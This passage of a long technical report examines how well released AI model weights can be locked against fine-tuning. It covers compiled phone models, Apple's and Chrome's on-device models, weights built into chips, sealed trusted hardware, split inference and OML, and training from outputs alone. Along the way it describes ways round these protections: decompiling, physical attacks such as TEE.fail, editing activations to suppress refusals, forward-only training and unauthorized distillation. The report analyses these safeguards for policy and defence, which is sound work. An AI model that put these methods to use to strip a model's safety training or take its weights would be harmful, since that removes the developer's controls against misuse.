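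This doesn't show that quantization protects a compiled model. The program still contains the weights as rounded integers, which are precise enough for fine-tuning with QLoRA. NeuroDeX converts them back to floating-point numbers with a short training process, and the copies probably lose accuracy in that step. A tool that kept the integers might produce more accurate copies.

For networks of this kind, less than an hour of computing removes the protection for everyone, so the locking factor is close to 1 here too. Building these tools took considerable skill, but later users don't have to repeat that work, and Wu and colleagues published their code.

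It is much less clear what would happen with a large language model. The studies by Wu and Liu covered only programs for ordinary processors. Both teams excluded GPUs and AI accelerators because the tools for reading those chips' machine code were missing or incomplete. NVIDIA supplies such a tool for its GPUs but keeps most details of the machine language secret. This is a large gap, because 54 percent of the apps with models that Sun and colleagues found in 2020 used the phone's GPU. Language models were also hard to compile at the time. Liu and colleagues tried two small text networks, and only the newest version of one compiler handled both.

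The developers of the programs in these tests also did not try to hide anything. Wu and colleagues knew of no obfuscated compiled networks in 2022 and excluded them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites two methods proposed in 2024, one that replaces the model file with generated program code and one that combines obfuscated operations with each other. Such methods could slow recovery, but Cheng and colleagues' judgement that a determined reverse engineer will defeat software obfuscation applies to them too.

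### Apple's on-device model

Apple's operating systems include a language model that app developers can use through the Foundation Models framework. An app sends the model a request and gets an answer, without including any weights of its own. According to Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the framework also lets developers fine-tune the model with LoRA adapters.

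Training an adapter requires gradients through the base model, so Apple had to provide the model in a second form. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit with the base model's files, sample Python code for every training step and a program for packaging the finished adapter. Members of Apple's developer programme could download the toolkit after agreeing to its terms. Apple thus distributed the weights outside the operating system, so nobody had to extract them from an iPhone to train the model.

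The toolkit works on a Mac with 32 GB of memory or on a Linux computer with a GPU. Apple recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 MB, so Apple advises developers to keep adapters on a server and let each phone download the one it needs. Apple also suggests trying better prompts first and tells developers to test their adapters for safety.

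Apple let developers train and test adapters on their own machines without further permission, but required them to apply for what it calls an entitlement before putting one into a published app. An adapter works with only one version of the base model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple changed the model.

These restrictions depend on the model running inside Apple's operating system. The toolkit's sample code can also run the base model with an adapter on a Mac or a Linux machine, where no entitlement is needed and only the terms of use restrict what a trainer does with the model. Apple may accept this because the model is small and freely available models can do the same job for most purposes, though Apple hasn't given this as its reason.

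Apple has since ended adapter training. Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last and doesn't work with version 27 of the operating systems. When a developer asked about an update in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone who appears to be an Apple employee replied that Apple no longer supports adapters from version 27 on, without giving a reason. Developers who downloaded the toolkit still have the older model and can keep training it, but they can't use the resulting adapters with version 27.

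Apple can't take back copies of its model, but it can make existing adapters useless to the apps they were meant for by replacing the model on people's devices. Publishers of open weights don't have this kind of control.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser also has a built-in language model, Gemini Nano. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that Chrome downloads the model when a website or browser function first needs it. Chrome estimates the speed of the computer's GPU to choose between a version with about 4 billion weights and one with about 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable GPU can run the model on the CPU.

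On desktop computers, Chrome downloads the model as a file called weights.bin (Android Authority, *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy*, 2026). Google confirmed in August 2026 that the installed models take up about 4 GB (Android Authority, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, 2026). The controversy was about Chrome downloading such a large file without much explanation.

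A separate weight file is easier to copy than weights inside machine code. Someone who wants to train the model would still need to work out how the file arranges the numbers and how the layers fit together, but that is easier than decompiling a whole program.

Chrome also uses LoRA adapters. Its proofreading function, for example, needs one, which Chrome downloads along with the base model. As with Apple's model, each new version of the base model requires new adapters. But Google's instructions for developers cover only the adapters that Chrome downloads itself and include no equivalent of Apple's toolkit. Developers who follow them can use adapted versions of Gemini Nano but cannot make their own.

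### Weights built into a chip

A model's weights can also be made part of the hardware. In February 2026, the chip company Taalas presented the HC1, a chip with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. In the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times that of the fastest competitor. Taalas measured its chip's speed itself. Bajic also claims that the company can turn a new model into a chip within two months.

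The chip can run only the model built into it (heise online, *AI inference cast in silicon*). Its built-in weights can't change, which rules out ordinary fine-tuning. Bajic writes that the chip still supports fine-tuning through LoRA adapters, and the technology news site CNX Software (2026) repeats this. As in QLoRA, the large matrices stay fixed, and only the adapter must be in rewritable memory.

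Bajic doesn't explain where the adapters are meant to be trained. Llama's weights are public, so a trainer could presumably make one on ordinary GPUs. It would not match the chip exactly, because the HC1 stores its weights in a mixture of three and six bits, which Bajic admits lowers the quality of the answers. An adapter trained on Meta's 16-bit weights wouldn't correct for the rounding errors. Training on the rounded weights would give better results, but the trainer would need to know how Taalas rounded them.

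So far, Taalas offers the HC1 only through a chat demonstration and an online service, so customers don't have the chip itself. A developer could in principle sell devices with a private model built into their circuits and no way to load an adapter. Buyers could run the model at home, but to train it they would first have to read the weights out of the silicon or rebuild the model from its answers. Taalas and the designers of BitROM, the read-only chip for ternary models, have instead included support for adapters, because a chip that can't be adapted to new tasks is less useful to its owner.

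## Weights sealed in trusted hardware

The encrypted phone models leaked because each app had to decrypt its model into ordinary memory. In principle, trusted execution environments prevent this because the processor decrypts the weights only inside its protected area.

### From the encrypted file to the answer

A toy cipher shows what encryption does to a weight file. The four-bit weights from the earlier examples, 4, −2, 1 and −7, are 0100, 1110, 0001 and 1001 in binary. The developer draws a random key of the same length, say 1011 0110 1100 0011, and flips each bit of the weights wherever the key has a 1. The result is 1111 1000 1101 1010, which reads as −1, −8, −3 and −6. Flipping the same bits again restores the weights. To someone without the key, any four weights are equally likely to be the originals. Practical ciphers generate the long random-looking sequence from a short key, which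 stays the same size even for a file of several hundred gigabytes.

The developer can put the encrypted file on any website. Running it then takes six steps:

1. The user starts the developer's inference program in the protected area of a suitable processor.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret that its manufacturer built into the chip and sends both to the developer's key server. This is the remote attestation.
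4. The server checks that the signature comes from a real chip and that the hash matches the approved program.
5. If both checks succeed, the server sends the decryption key over a channel that ends inside the protected area.
6. The program decrypts the weights there, runs the forward pass and hands the user only the answer.

A user who adds a training step to the program changes its hash and gets no key. The arrangement depends on the manufacturer, since anyone who obtains a chip's signing secret can imitate that chip, and on whoever checks the signatures. Google Cloud used to check them itself for one of its protected services. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that customers can now have Intel check the environment independently before it receives any keys.

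### Training inside the protected area

None of the six steps rules out training. The hash identifies a program, and the developer decides which programs to approve. If an approved program contains a backward pass, the user can train the model without seeing its weights. Google Cloud already sells protected computing for this kind of training. Lugani and Narjala describe inference and fine-tuning as equally suitable uses, and *How Confidential Computing lays the foundation for trusted AI* (Lugani and Haridas, 2025) mentions several parties training a model together and companies sharing proprietary models.

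A developer could therefore allow some fine-tuning and block the rest. The approved program might accept a user's examples, train a LoRA adapter on them, test the adapted model on a set of harmful requests, and activate the adapter only if the model still refuses them. The adapter would stay sealed along with the weights. A group could then adapt a model to a minority language on its own machine and keep its texts private. Neither DLR-Lock nor a secret mask allows this. No developer appears to have distributed a model this way.

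The automatic check would be the weak point. The fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo went through OpenAI's service, where the company could inspect the data and close accounts. A developer that promises not to look at users' data would have to rely on the tests built into the program. The developer could still replace a program that proved too permissive by refusing to send keys to the old version.

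The approved program also controls whether users can see the model's activations. If it hides them, nobody can edit the activations to suppress refusals, which is possible with all the readable releases. Clever prompts and loops that turn the model into an agent would still work, since they need only the model's answers.

### Gemini on customers' servers

Google's best models normally run only in its own data centres. Some banks, hospitals and government agencies can't send their data there, so in April 2025 Google announced that it would bring Gemini to customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, which installs Google's cloud software on site (Shirodkar 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*).

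Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud comes in two versions. The air-gapped version has no outside connection and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own server and needs the internet. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the release of the air-gapped version in August 2025 and noted that both its processors and its GPUs support protected computing. The connected version followed as a public preview on 3 September (Google Cloud, *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes*, 2025). In April 2026 Google added its latest Gemini Flash models to the connected version, also as a preview (Sambi, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026).

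Google Cloud describes the connected version in most detail. It works only on one particular Dell server, which the customer buys, with two Intel processors, eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and two terabytes of memory. A Google technician visits to install the software. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the documented release, runs in confidential virtual machines, which are protected areas large enough to hold an operating system and all its programs. The server has to stay in contact with Google to keep its attestation valid. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

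Google can therefore switch off a model running on somebody else's property. An air-gapped server can't report to Google every half hour, so there Google has to rely more on having supplied the machine.

Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists "model weights and prompt data in use" as protected, but doesn't name the people they need protection from. NVIDIA, whose GPUs the product uses, is more specific. It says that nobody can view or modify the customer's prompts and fine-tuning data, and that the model's owner can guard against unauthorized access and tampering. The customer wants to keep its data from outsiders, possibly including Google, while Google wants to keep the weights from everyone else, especially the customer, who owns the server and is best placed to take them.

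Customers also have few means of training the model. They reach it through two local interfaces, one for chatting and one for listing the available models (Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*). Shirodkar recommends retrieval, in which software looks up relevant company documents and adds them to the prompt, and says this removes the need for fine-tuning or retraining.

Google's Gemini offer shows that a company will put a valuable model on a customer's premises if it trusts the hardware enough. But Google also has a contract with each customer, knows where each server is, and sends its own technician. Those safeguards would disappear if anyone with a suitable computer could download the encrypted file, so this is weak evidence that a sealed public release would be safe.

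### The cost in speed

Older protected areas were part of the main processor, which multiplies matrices far more slowly than a GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, found that running a whole neural network there could be up to 50 times slower. At that extreme, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take more than eight minutes.

NVIDIA has since extended the protection to its data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that the protected GPUs run at 98 percent of their unprotected speed, so the 10 seconds become 10.2. This is the seller's own figure, but even a loss several times larger would be small next to the slowdowns of TaylorMLP and DLR-Lock. The model's answers also don't get worse, because the program uses the original weights. Sealing on these GPUs therefore easily meets the first condition of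 model locking, that the released model stays useful.

Phones and home computers don't have these GPUs, and their protected areas are small. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) still considers it impractical to run an entire state-of-the-art language model inside such an area. Researchers have therefore tried protecting only part of the model and running the heavy arithmetic on the ordinary GPU.

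### Models split between protected and ordinary hardware

The simplest split keeps a few layers in the protected area and sends the rest to the GPU in readable form. Zhang and colleagues sorted ten published designs into five types and tested one of each. Four of the tested designs protected the last layer, the first four layers, the largest 1 percent of the weights, and a random 20 percent of the layers, respectively. The fifth protected all the activation functions and disguised the weights it left outside the protected area.

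The test models were classifiers that return only a label, such as the name of the object in a picture. The adversary could query the model a limited number of times and use anything publicly available, including models similar to the one the developer had started from. Zhang and colleagues measured how accurate a stolen copy became, compared with a copy made when the whole model was sealed.

| What the adversary could read | Accuracy of the stolen copy, relative to a fully sealed model |
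|---|---|
| Nothing but labels | 1 |
| The unprotected part of a split model | 3.76 to 3.92 |
| The whole model | 4.24 |

The split designs thus removed only 10 to 15 percent of the advantage that an adversary gets from reading everything. Results were similar in a second test, where the adversary tried to determine whether a given example had been in the training data. Scores were 1.16 to 1.28 times the sealed baseline for the split designs and 1.36 times for an unprotected model.

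Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which developers usually work, fine-tuning a public model on private data before deciding which part to protect. By then, fine-tuning has changed weights throughout the model, so no small part contains everything that is private. Protecting more layers helps, but the amount of protection needed varied so much between models and datasets that a developer would have to work it out again each time.

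The paper's own design, TEESlice, reverses the order. It leaves the public model unchanged outside the protected area and trains small private additions that run only inside it. In the paper's tests, this protected the private part as well as sealing the whole model did, with less than a tenth of the overhead and no loss of accuracy. The idea resembles a sealed LoRA adapter on a frozen public model. It suits a company that has adapted someone else's open model, but doesn't help a developer whose entire model is private, because there is no public part to leave outside. The tests assumed that the protected area itself leaks nothing.

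Designs for language models mostly send the large matrix multiplications to the GPU in disguised form and keep the light operations, such as normalization, in the protected area. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists reordering columns, rescaling them and adding random numbers among the disguises. Rescaling is easy to follow with the original four weights, 0.53, −0.25, 0.08 and −0.98. Suppose the protected program multiplies them by the secret factors 2, −4, 5 and 0.5. The GPU receives 1.06, 1.00, 0.40 and −0.49. The program divides the inputs 1, 2, 0 and −1 by the same factors, which gives 0.5, −0.5, 0 and −2, and the GPU computes

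0.5 × 1.06 − 0.5 × 1.00 + 0 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.49 = 0.53 − 0.50 + 0 + 0.98 = 1.01,

the same output as before. This is a weight symmetry like those in SpecDef, except that the factors which undo it stay in the protected area instead of in the published file.

The disguise has to be quick to compute, or applying it would take the protected area as much time as it saves, and quick disguises have repeatedly proved weak. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* reports such weaknesses in designs that prepare their random numbers in advance to save time.

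### Physical access

Full sealing avoids these problems as long as the protected area stays secure. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection of current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also exposes the secrets used for attestation, which undermines NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. A key server could then accept an unprotected machine as protected.

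The finding has wide effects because the whole industry relies on so few products. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* quotes the technology site Ars Technica as saying it is hard to overstate how much entire industries rely on these three companies' systems.

Neither processor maker disputed the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the work doesn't change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Two earlier findings that Intel mentions, Wiretap and Battering RAM, concerned an older generation of its server processors, while the new work covers the fourth and fifth generations and the Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says the company plans no mitigation.

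Makers sometimes release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that AMD released fixes in December 2025 for a different attack that requires physical access, although it considered that attack out of scope too.

The hardware makers' decision to exclude physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where locked doors and guards keep strangers away from the machines and the main worry is other software on the same server. In a sealed public release, however, the machine belongs to the person the developer wants to keep out, who can work on it in private for as long as necessary. Such a release would therefore need protection against the attacks that the makers exclude.

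This also matters for Gemini, because the processor in Google's certified server is a fifth-generation Xeon, one of the generations Intel names. Nobody appears to have reported the theft of a Gemini model from a customer's server, and Google may have further safeguards it doesn't describe. A known business that signed a contract also has much more to lose than an anonymous downloader.

### One leaked copy and many devices

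As with the other releases, one successful extraction is enough. Giving each device its own encryption key doesn't help, since all the files decrypt to the same weights. Suppose that each owner, independently of the others, has a small chance p of extracting and leaking the model. With n devices, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Devices | Chance of at least one leak if p is 1 in 10,000 |
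|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.99% |

The value of p is invented, but the pattern holds for any small chance. Popular open models reach far more people than this. Casper and colleagues put the downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. If each download went to a separate device and one owner in ten million leaked the weights, the chance of a leak would be 26 percent after one month. Many downloads are repeats, which lowers the figure.

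The formula probably understates the risk of a leak, because leaks don't come from average owners. A skilled group that wants the model only has to buy one suitable machine, so the number of devices matters less than whether the developer sells to strangers. Weights on a few dozen servers at known companies, as with Gemini, may stay sealed for years, but a mass-market release would have to withstand the most capable buyer.

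A leak abruptly lowers the locking factor to 1 for everybody. Until then, the factor may be enormous, because an adversary's only routes to training are extracting the weights and imitating the model's answers.

Attestation still limits some of the damage. The developer can refuse keys to processors that lack the maker's repair for a fault, and can withhold future models from a type of chip that no longer seems safe.

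### Homomorphic encryption and device-bound models

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without trusted hardware. In a deliberately weak example, the developer multiplies the whole-number weights 4, −2, 1 and −7 by a secret 7 and publishes 28, −14, 7 and −49. With the inputs 1, 2, 0 and −1, the user gets 28 − 28 + 0 + 49 = 49. The developer, who alone knows the secret, divides this by 7 to get 7, then multiplies by the step of 0.14 to get 0.98, the output of the rounded weights in the first section. Anyone could guess this secret, but the security of real schemes rests on hard mathematical problems.

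Cheng and colleagues sketch a version in which the developer encrypts every weight and keeps the decryption key. Users run the model themselves but have to send each encrypted output to the developer for decryption. The method works only on whole numbers, so the developer must quantize the model first. Even a 1,000-fold slowdown would make a 10-second answer take nearly three hours.

Homomorphic encryption doesn't strictly prevent training. Since it allows any calculation on encrypted numbers, a user could in principle compute an encrypted gradient and update the encrypted weights without reading either. The developer might then decrypt the altered model's answers without noticing the change. Computing on encrypted numbers is so slow that this is a theoretical worry for language models.

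A developer can also bind a model to one device by encrypting or scrambling its weights with a secret that only that device's chip holds. This stops casual sharing, because a copied file is useless on another computer. But the chip must still unscramble the weights to run the model, so an owner who can read its memory gets ordinary weights. Binding therefore adds little to the protection the hardware already provides.

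### Split inference and OML

A more practical approach is to keep a small part of the model on the developer's server and let users run the rest, which is most of the arithmetic, on their own computers. Cheng and colleagues describe this as holding back a little "critical compute" to secure the rest. The developer can stop running its part at any time. Someone who wants to train the model doesn't have that part and can't send gradients through it unless the server computes them.

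The server has to take part in every token, however, because a language model needs each token before it can compute the next. With a delay of 50 milliseconds per exchange, the model can't write more than 20 tokens a second, no matter how fast the user's computer is. The numbers the user's computer sends may also reveal something about the text, which would weaken the privacy that makes local models attractive.

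How much of the model to withhold is a trade-off, because a theorem by Cheng and colleagues suggests that in split inference a smaller withheld part is easier to reconstruct. According to the theorem, the number of authorized answers that suffices to learn a function grows in proportion to the function's complexity and to the inverse square of the error the adversary accepts. Halving the acceptable error therefore quadruples that number. The developer can respond by limiting how many answers each user gets.

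OML (open-access, monetizable and loyal) is Cheng and colleagues' broader proposal for models that need a permission token for each request. To get a token, the user sends the owner a short code computed from the prompt. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a model would be possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong kind of program hiding, existed for such models. This technique disguises programs so that two that compute the same function are impossible to tell apart. Nobody has made it practical at anything near the size of a language model.

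In the meantime, they suggest that developers seal a few layers in hardware or encrypt them, and use obfuscation to hide a permission check in the others. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless expect developers to find such constructions impractical, because they require special hardware, add computation or make the model awkward to use. One compromise is to offer the model as an ordinary online service and also publish the slow, protected version, so that customers who suspect the service of cheating can check its answers against that version.

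Casper and colleagues regard partial access mainly as a stage before publishing the weights. Their list of safeguards includes first offering a model in restricted form, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and revise its plans. Sealed servers at selected customers or split inference could serve this purpose, because both are reversible as long as nobody has extracted or rebuilt the model.

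The version that Cheng and colleagues built, OML 1.0, doesn't try to control use in advance. It trains secret questions with unusual answers into an ordinary model, so that the owner can later prove where a suspicious service got its model. They put 24,576 of these question-answer pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a measurable loss of ability. The pairs are meant to survive fine-tuning, so the owner should be able to identify a retrained model, but they don't prevent retraining. OML 1.0 also can't detect people who use the model privately.

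## Training from outputs alone: gradient-free search and distillation

Most of the releases above withhold something that the backward pass needs or make that pass more computationally demanding. But people can train without a backward pass. A user who can change some of a model's numbers can try a change, run the model and keep the change if the result improves. A user who can't change anything can still collect the model's answers and train another model on them.

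### Estimating slopes with forward passes

Zeroth-order training estimates a weight's slope by running the model twice, once with the weight slightly higher and once with it slightly lower:

slope ≈ (error at x + ε − error at x − ε) / 2ε

Suppose the error is (x − 3)², x is 1 and the nudge ε is 0.1. The error is 3.61 at 1.1 and 4.41 at 0.9, so the estimated slope is −0.8 / 0.2 = −4. The exact formula, 2 × (x − 3), also gives −4.

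Nudging one weight at a time would take two forward passes per weight, or 16 billion passes per training step for a model with 8 billion weights. Trainers therefore nudge all the weights at once in a random pattern. The four weights from the first section have slopes of −1, −2, 0 and 1. Raising all four by 0.01 changes the output from 1.01 to 1.03 and the error to 0.2304. Lowering all four by 0.01 gives an output of 0.99 and an error of 0.2704. The slope along this pattern is −0.04 / 0.02 = −2. The trainer uses this number as the slope estimate for every weight, reversing the sign for weights that the pattern nudged the other way.

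| Pattern of nudges | Slope along the pattern | Estimated slopes of the four weights |
|---|---|---|
| +, +, +, + | −2 | −2, −2, −2, −2 |
| +, +, −, − | −4 | −4, −4, 4, 4 |
| +, −, +, − | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| +, −, −, + | 2 | 2, −2, −2, 2 |
| Average | | −1, −2, 0, 1 |

Each row alone is a poor estimate. The third weight has no effect on the error, but three of the rows give it a slope anyway. These false slopes cancel out in the average. Getting that exact average took four patterns for four weights, so a model with billions of weights would need billions of patterns. In practice a trainer uses one or a few random patterns per step and takes small steps, so the noise averages out over many steps. In the standard analysis, the number of steps grows with the number of trained weights. Training only a few of a model's numbers reduces the noise, because fewer of them receive false slopes.

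### MeZO and its quantized successor

Zeroth-order training can work for language models, although this reasoning suggests it should be hopelessly slow. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) presented MeZO, which needed no more memory than running the model, up to 12 times less than ordinary fine-tuning, and gave comparable results on several tasks. According to *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), the difference in performance was under 1 percent on 7 of 11 tasks. Malladi and colleagues explain that a well-pretrained model with a suitable task prompt needs only a modest adjustment, so the number of weights matters less than the theory suggests. However, MeZO needs many iterations and works only with appropriately written prompts, according to *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2024).

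It also works on fairly large models. In *Enhancing Zeroth-order Fine-tuning for Language Models with Low-rank Structures* (2024), MeZO raised the accuracy of OPT-66B, an older Meta model with 66 billion weights, from 57.5 to 92.0 percent on judging whether film reviews were positive. On a harder test about the meaning of words in context, accuracy rose only from 50.6 to 57.8 percent.

MeZO works by changing weights by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with four-bit weights. *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces QZO, a method that leaves the stored whole numbers unchanged and adjusts the steps that multiply them. For the rounded weights 4, −2, 1 and −7 and the usual inputs, the output is 7 times the step, so a step of 0.14 gives 0.98, while the target is 1.51. The error is 0.2116 with a step of 0.15 and 0.36 with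 a step of 0.13, which gives a slope of −7.42. Subtracting a hundredth of the slope raises the step to 0.214 and the output to 1.50. In the models Shang and colleagues trained, every 128 weights share a step, so QZO trains about 50 million numbers instead of 7 or 8 billion.

They used 1,000 training examples per task. The table shows scores in percent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on four of their five tests.

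| Method | Memory | Film reviews | Does one sentence imply another? | Yes/no questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, 4 bits | – | 58.7 | 50.2 | 65.0 | 59.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, 16 bits | 31.9 GB | 93.7 | 71.5 | 83.4 | 84.9 |
| MeZO, 16 bits | 20.5 GB | 92.5 | 70.0 | 83.4 | 86.9 |
| QZO, 4 bits | 6.3 GB | 93.0 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 88.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning might have done better with a stronger optimizer, since Shang and colleagues used plain gradient descent to save compute. QZO's gains were smaller on a model with 13 billion two-bit weights. Its score on film reviews rose from 57.6 to 80.5 percent, but three of the other four test scores improved by 4 points or less. Training also often collapsed until Shang and colleagues capped the size of the estimated slope.

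MeZO saves memory but needs much more arithmetic than ordinary fine-tuning. On the film reviews, Shang and colleagues count 1.13 × 10¹⁸ operations for MeZO on Llama-3.1-8B, about 46 times the 2.48 × 10¹⁶ for ordinary fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues nevertheless report that MeZO can take as little as half the GPU-hours, probably because a large model can need several GPUs for the backward pass and only one for MeZO.

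For QZO, the reported count for the similarly sized Llama-2-7B is only 2.26 × 10¹⁶ operations, slightly less than for ordinary fine-tuning. This is hard to believe, because QZO ran 20,000 steps of 16 texts with two forward passes per text, or 640,000 passes in total. At two operations per weight and token, the reported count would allow fewer than three tokens per text. The true factor for QZO is probably closer to MeZO's.

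### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies apply the same idea to a group of nudges at once. The trainer makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to each, scores them all, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored above average. The first example is the case of two copies with opposite nudges. If the score is the negative of the error, x = 1.1 scores −3.61 and x = 0.9 scores −4.41. Rescaling these scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives 1 and −1, so x moves up towards 3. The score can be anything a program can compute, such as the share of problems solved, which makes evolution strategies an alternative to reinforcement learning.

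Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies per step for networks with a few million weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies and changed every weight in models of up to 8 billion weights. Their task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the method with GRPO, described earlier, and the older PPO. The table gives the percentage of problems each method solved, with the better of two settings shown for GRPO.

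| Model | No training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods attempted the same number of training problems, but in most cases evolution strategies needed less than a fifth of them to match reinforcement learning. Blocking the backward pass would therefore not have made training more expensive on this task.

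However, Countdown is a narrow test, and reinforcement learning is known to give uneven results on it across models. Qiu and colleagues can't yet explain why 30 copies are enough. In their ICML slides, they claim only that the method "performs competitively" on mathematics benchmarks.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results for models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually do slightly better when they have one attempt per question. With about two or more attempts, models trained with evolution strategies solve more questions, because reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model tries. Both studies come largely from Cognizant's AI lab, and neither covers long tasks with tools.

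*Quantized Evolution Strategies* (Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu, 2026), from the same lab, adapts the method to change the whole numbers in a quantized file. The desired change is usually much smaller than 1 and rounding would erase it, so the trainer carries the remainder over to the next step. If the desired change is 0.2 at each step and the trainer keeps 90 percent of the remainder, the running total is 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.54, which rounds to 1 and changes the stored number. The remainders serve the same purpose as master weights. Storing them would take more memory than the model, so the program recomputes them from the random seeds and scores of the last 50 steps.

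This raised a four-bit Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights from 2.8 to 31.9 percent on Countdown. *QuZO* (2025), an earlier zeroth-order method that doesn't carry over remainders, reached 14.3 percent. The model with 1.5 billion weights scored 3.5 percent before training, 5.3 with QuZO and 16.0 with the new method. Gradients are still worth using when they can be computed, since *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) reports that a search guided by gradients can beat one without them.

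### Releases whose numbers the user can change

| Form of release | What the user can nudge |
|---|---|
| Quantized weights | The steps, the whole numbers or an added adapter |
| Rewritten weights | Every weight |
| Compiled program | The weights in the file, once the user has found them |
| Sealed hardware | Nothing, unless the approved program accepts an adapter |

The experiments show that quantized releases are the easiest case. Among releases whose weights were rewritten, a SpecDef model would probably resist at first, because a small change along one of its inflated directions changes the output enormously, but an informed user would undo the rewriting before starting.

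Forward-only training avoids DLR-Lock's extra activation memory and can use Apple's fast kernels. Sakamoto and colleagues don't discuss this attack. It would be a poor choice for imitating examples because it needs 46 times the arithmetic, far more than the factor of 6.4 they measured for ordinary training. It looks better for reinforcement learning, where evolution strategies can compete with gradient methods, though nobody appears to have tried it with DLR-Lock. In that setting, the locked 0.6-billion-weight model needs about twice as much compute per forward pass as the original, plus whatever its unusual structure adds.

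To train a compiled model by gradient-free search, a trainer only needs to know which bytes are weights and how the program encodes them. Running the program then gives the scores. This should be less work than decompiling, where the hard part is recovering the model's structure, but no published experiment seems to have tested it on a compiled language model.

### Training a new model on the answers

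Distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the answers of another (the teacher), works even when the user can't change any of the teacher's weights. In the common case, which *SODA* (2026) describes, the student is already pretrained and its trainer sees only the teacher's text. The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the idea of copying a model from its outputs to 2016, when researchers first copied simple models through paid prediction services. Later work in this area distinguished copies that match the teacher on ordinary inputs from copies that match it on all inputs, including deliberately misleading ones. Someone who wants a trainable substitute needs only the first kind.

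A teacher's text gives a student model less information than the probabilities behind it. If the teacher gives a certain next word a probability of 0.7, a student that sees the probabilities learns this from one run, while a student that sees only the chosen word needs about 84 answers to estimate it with a standard error of 0.05. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this loss of information as the main drawback of distilling from text. Releases with readable weights expose the probabilities, while a sealed program can be designed to return only text.

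The cost of distillation depends mostly on the student's initial weights. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling a comparable model from a locked model's outputs costs the same order of magnitude as pretraining. A student that starts from random weights has to learn language, facts and reasoning from scratch.

Starting from an open model avoids most of this. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes distillation as a way for smaller models to perform well without the compute needed to train from scratch, and as a way to copy models behind paid services without permission. Someone who wants to teach an open model one skill might collect 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. At 50 tokens per second, a home computer generates these 10 million tokens in about 56 hours. Microsoft pretrained its small BitNet model on 4 trillion tokens, 400,000 times as many.

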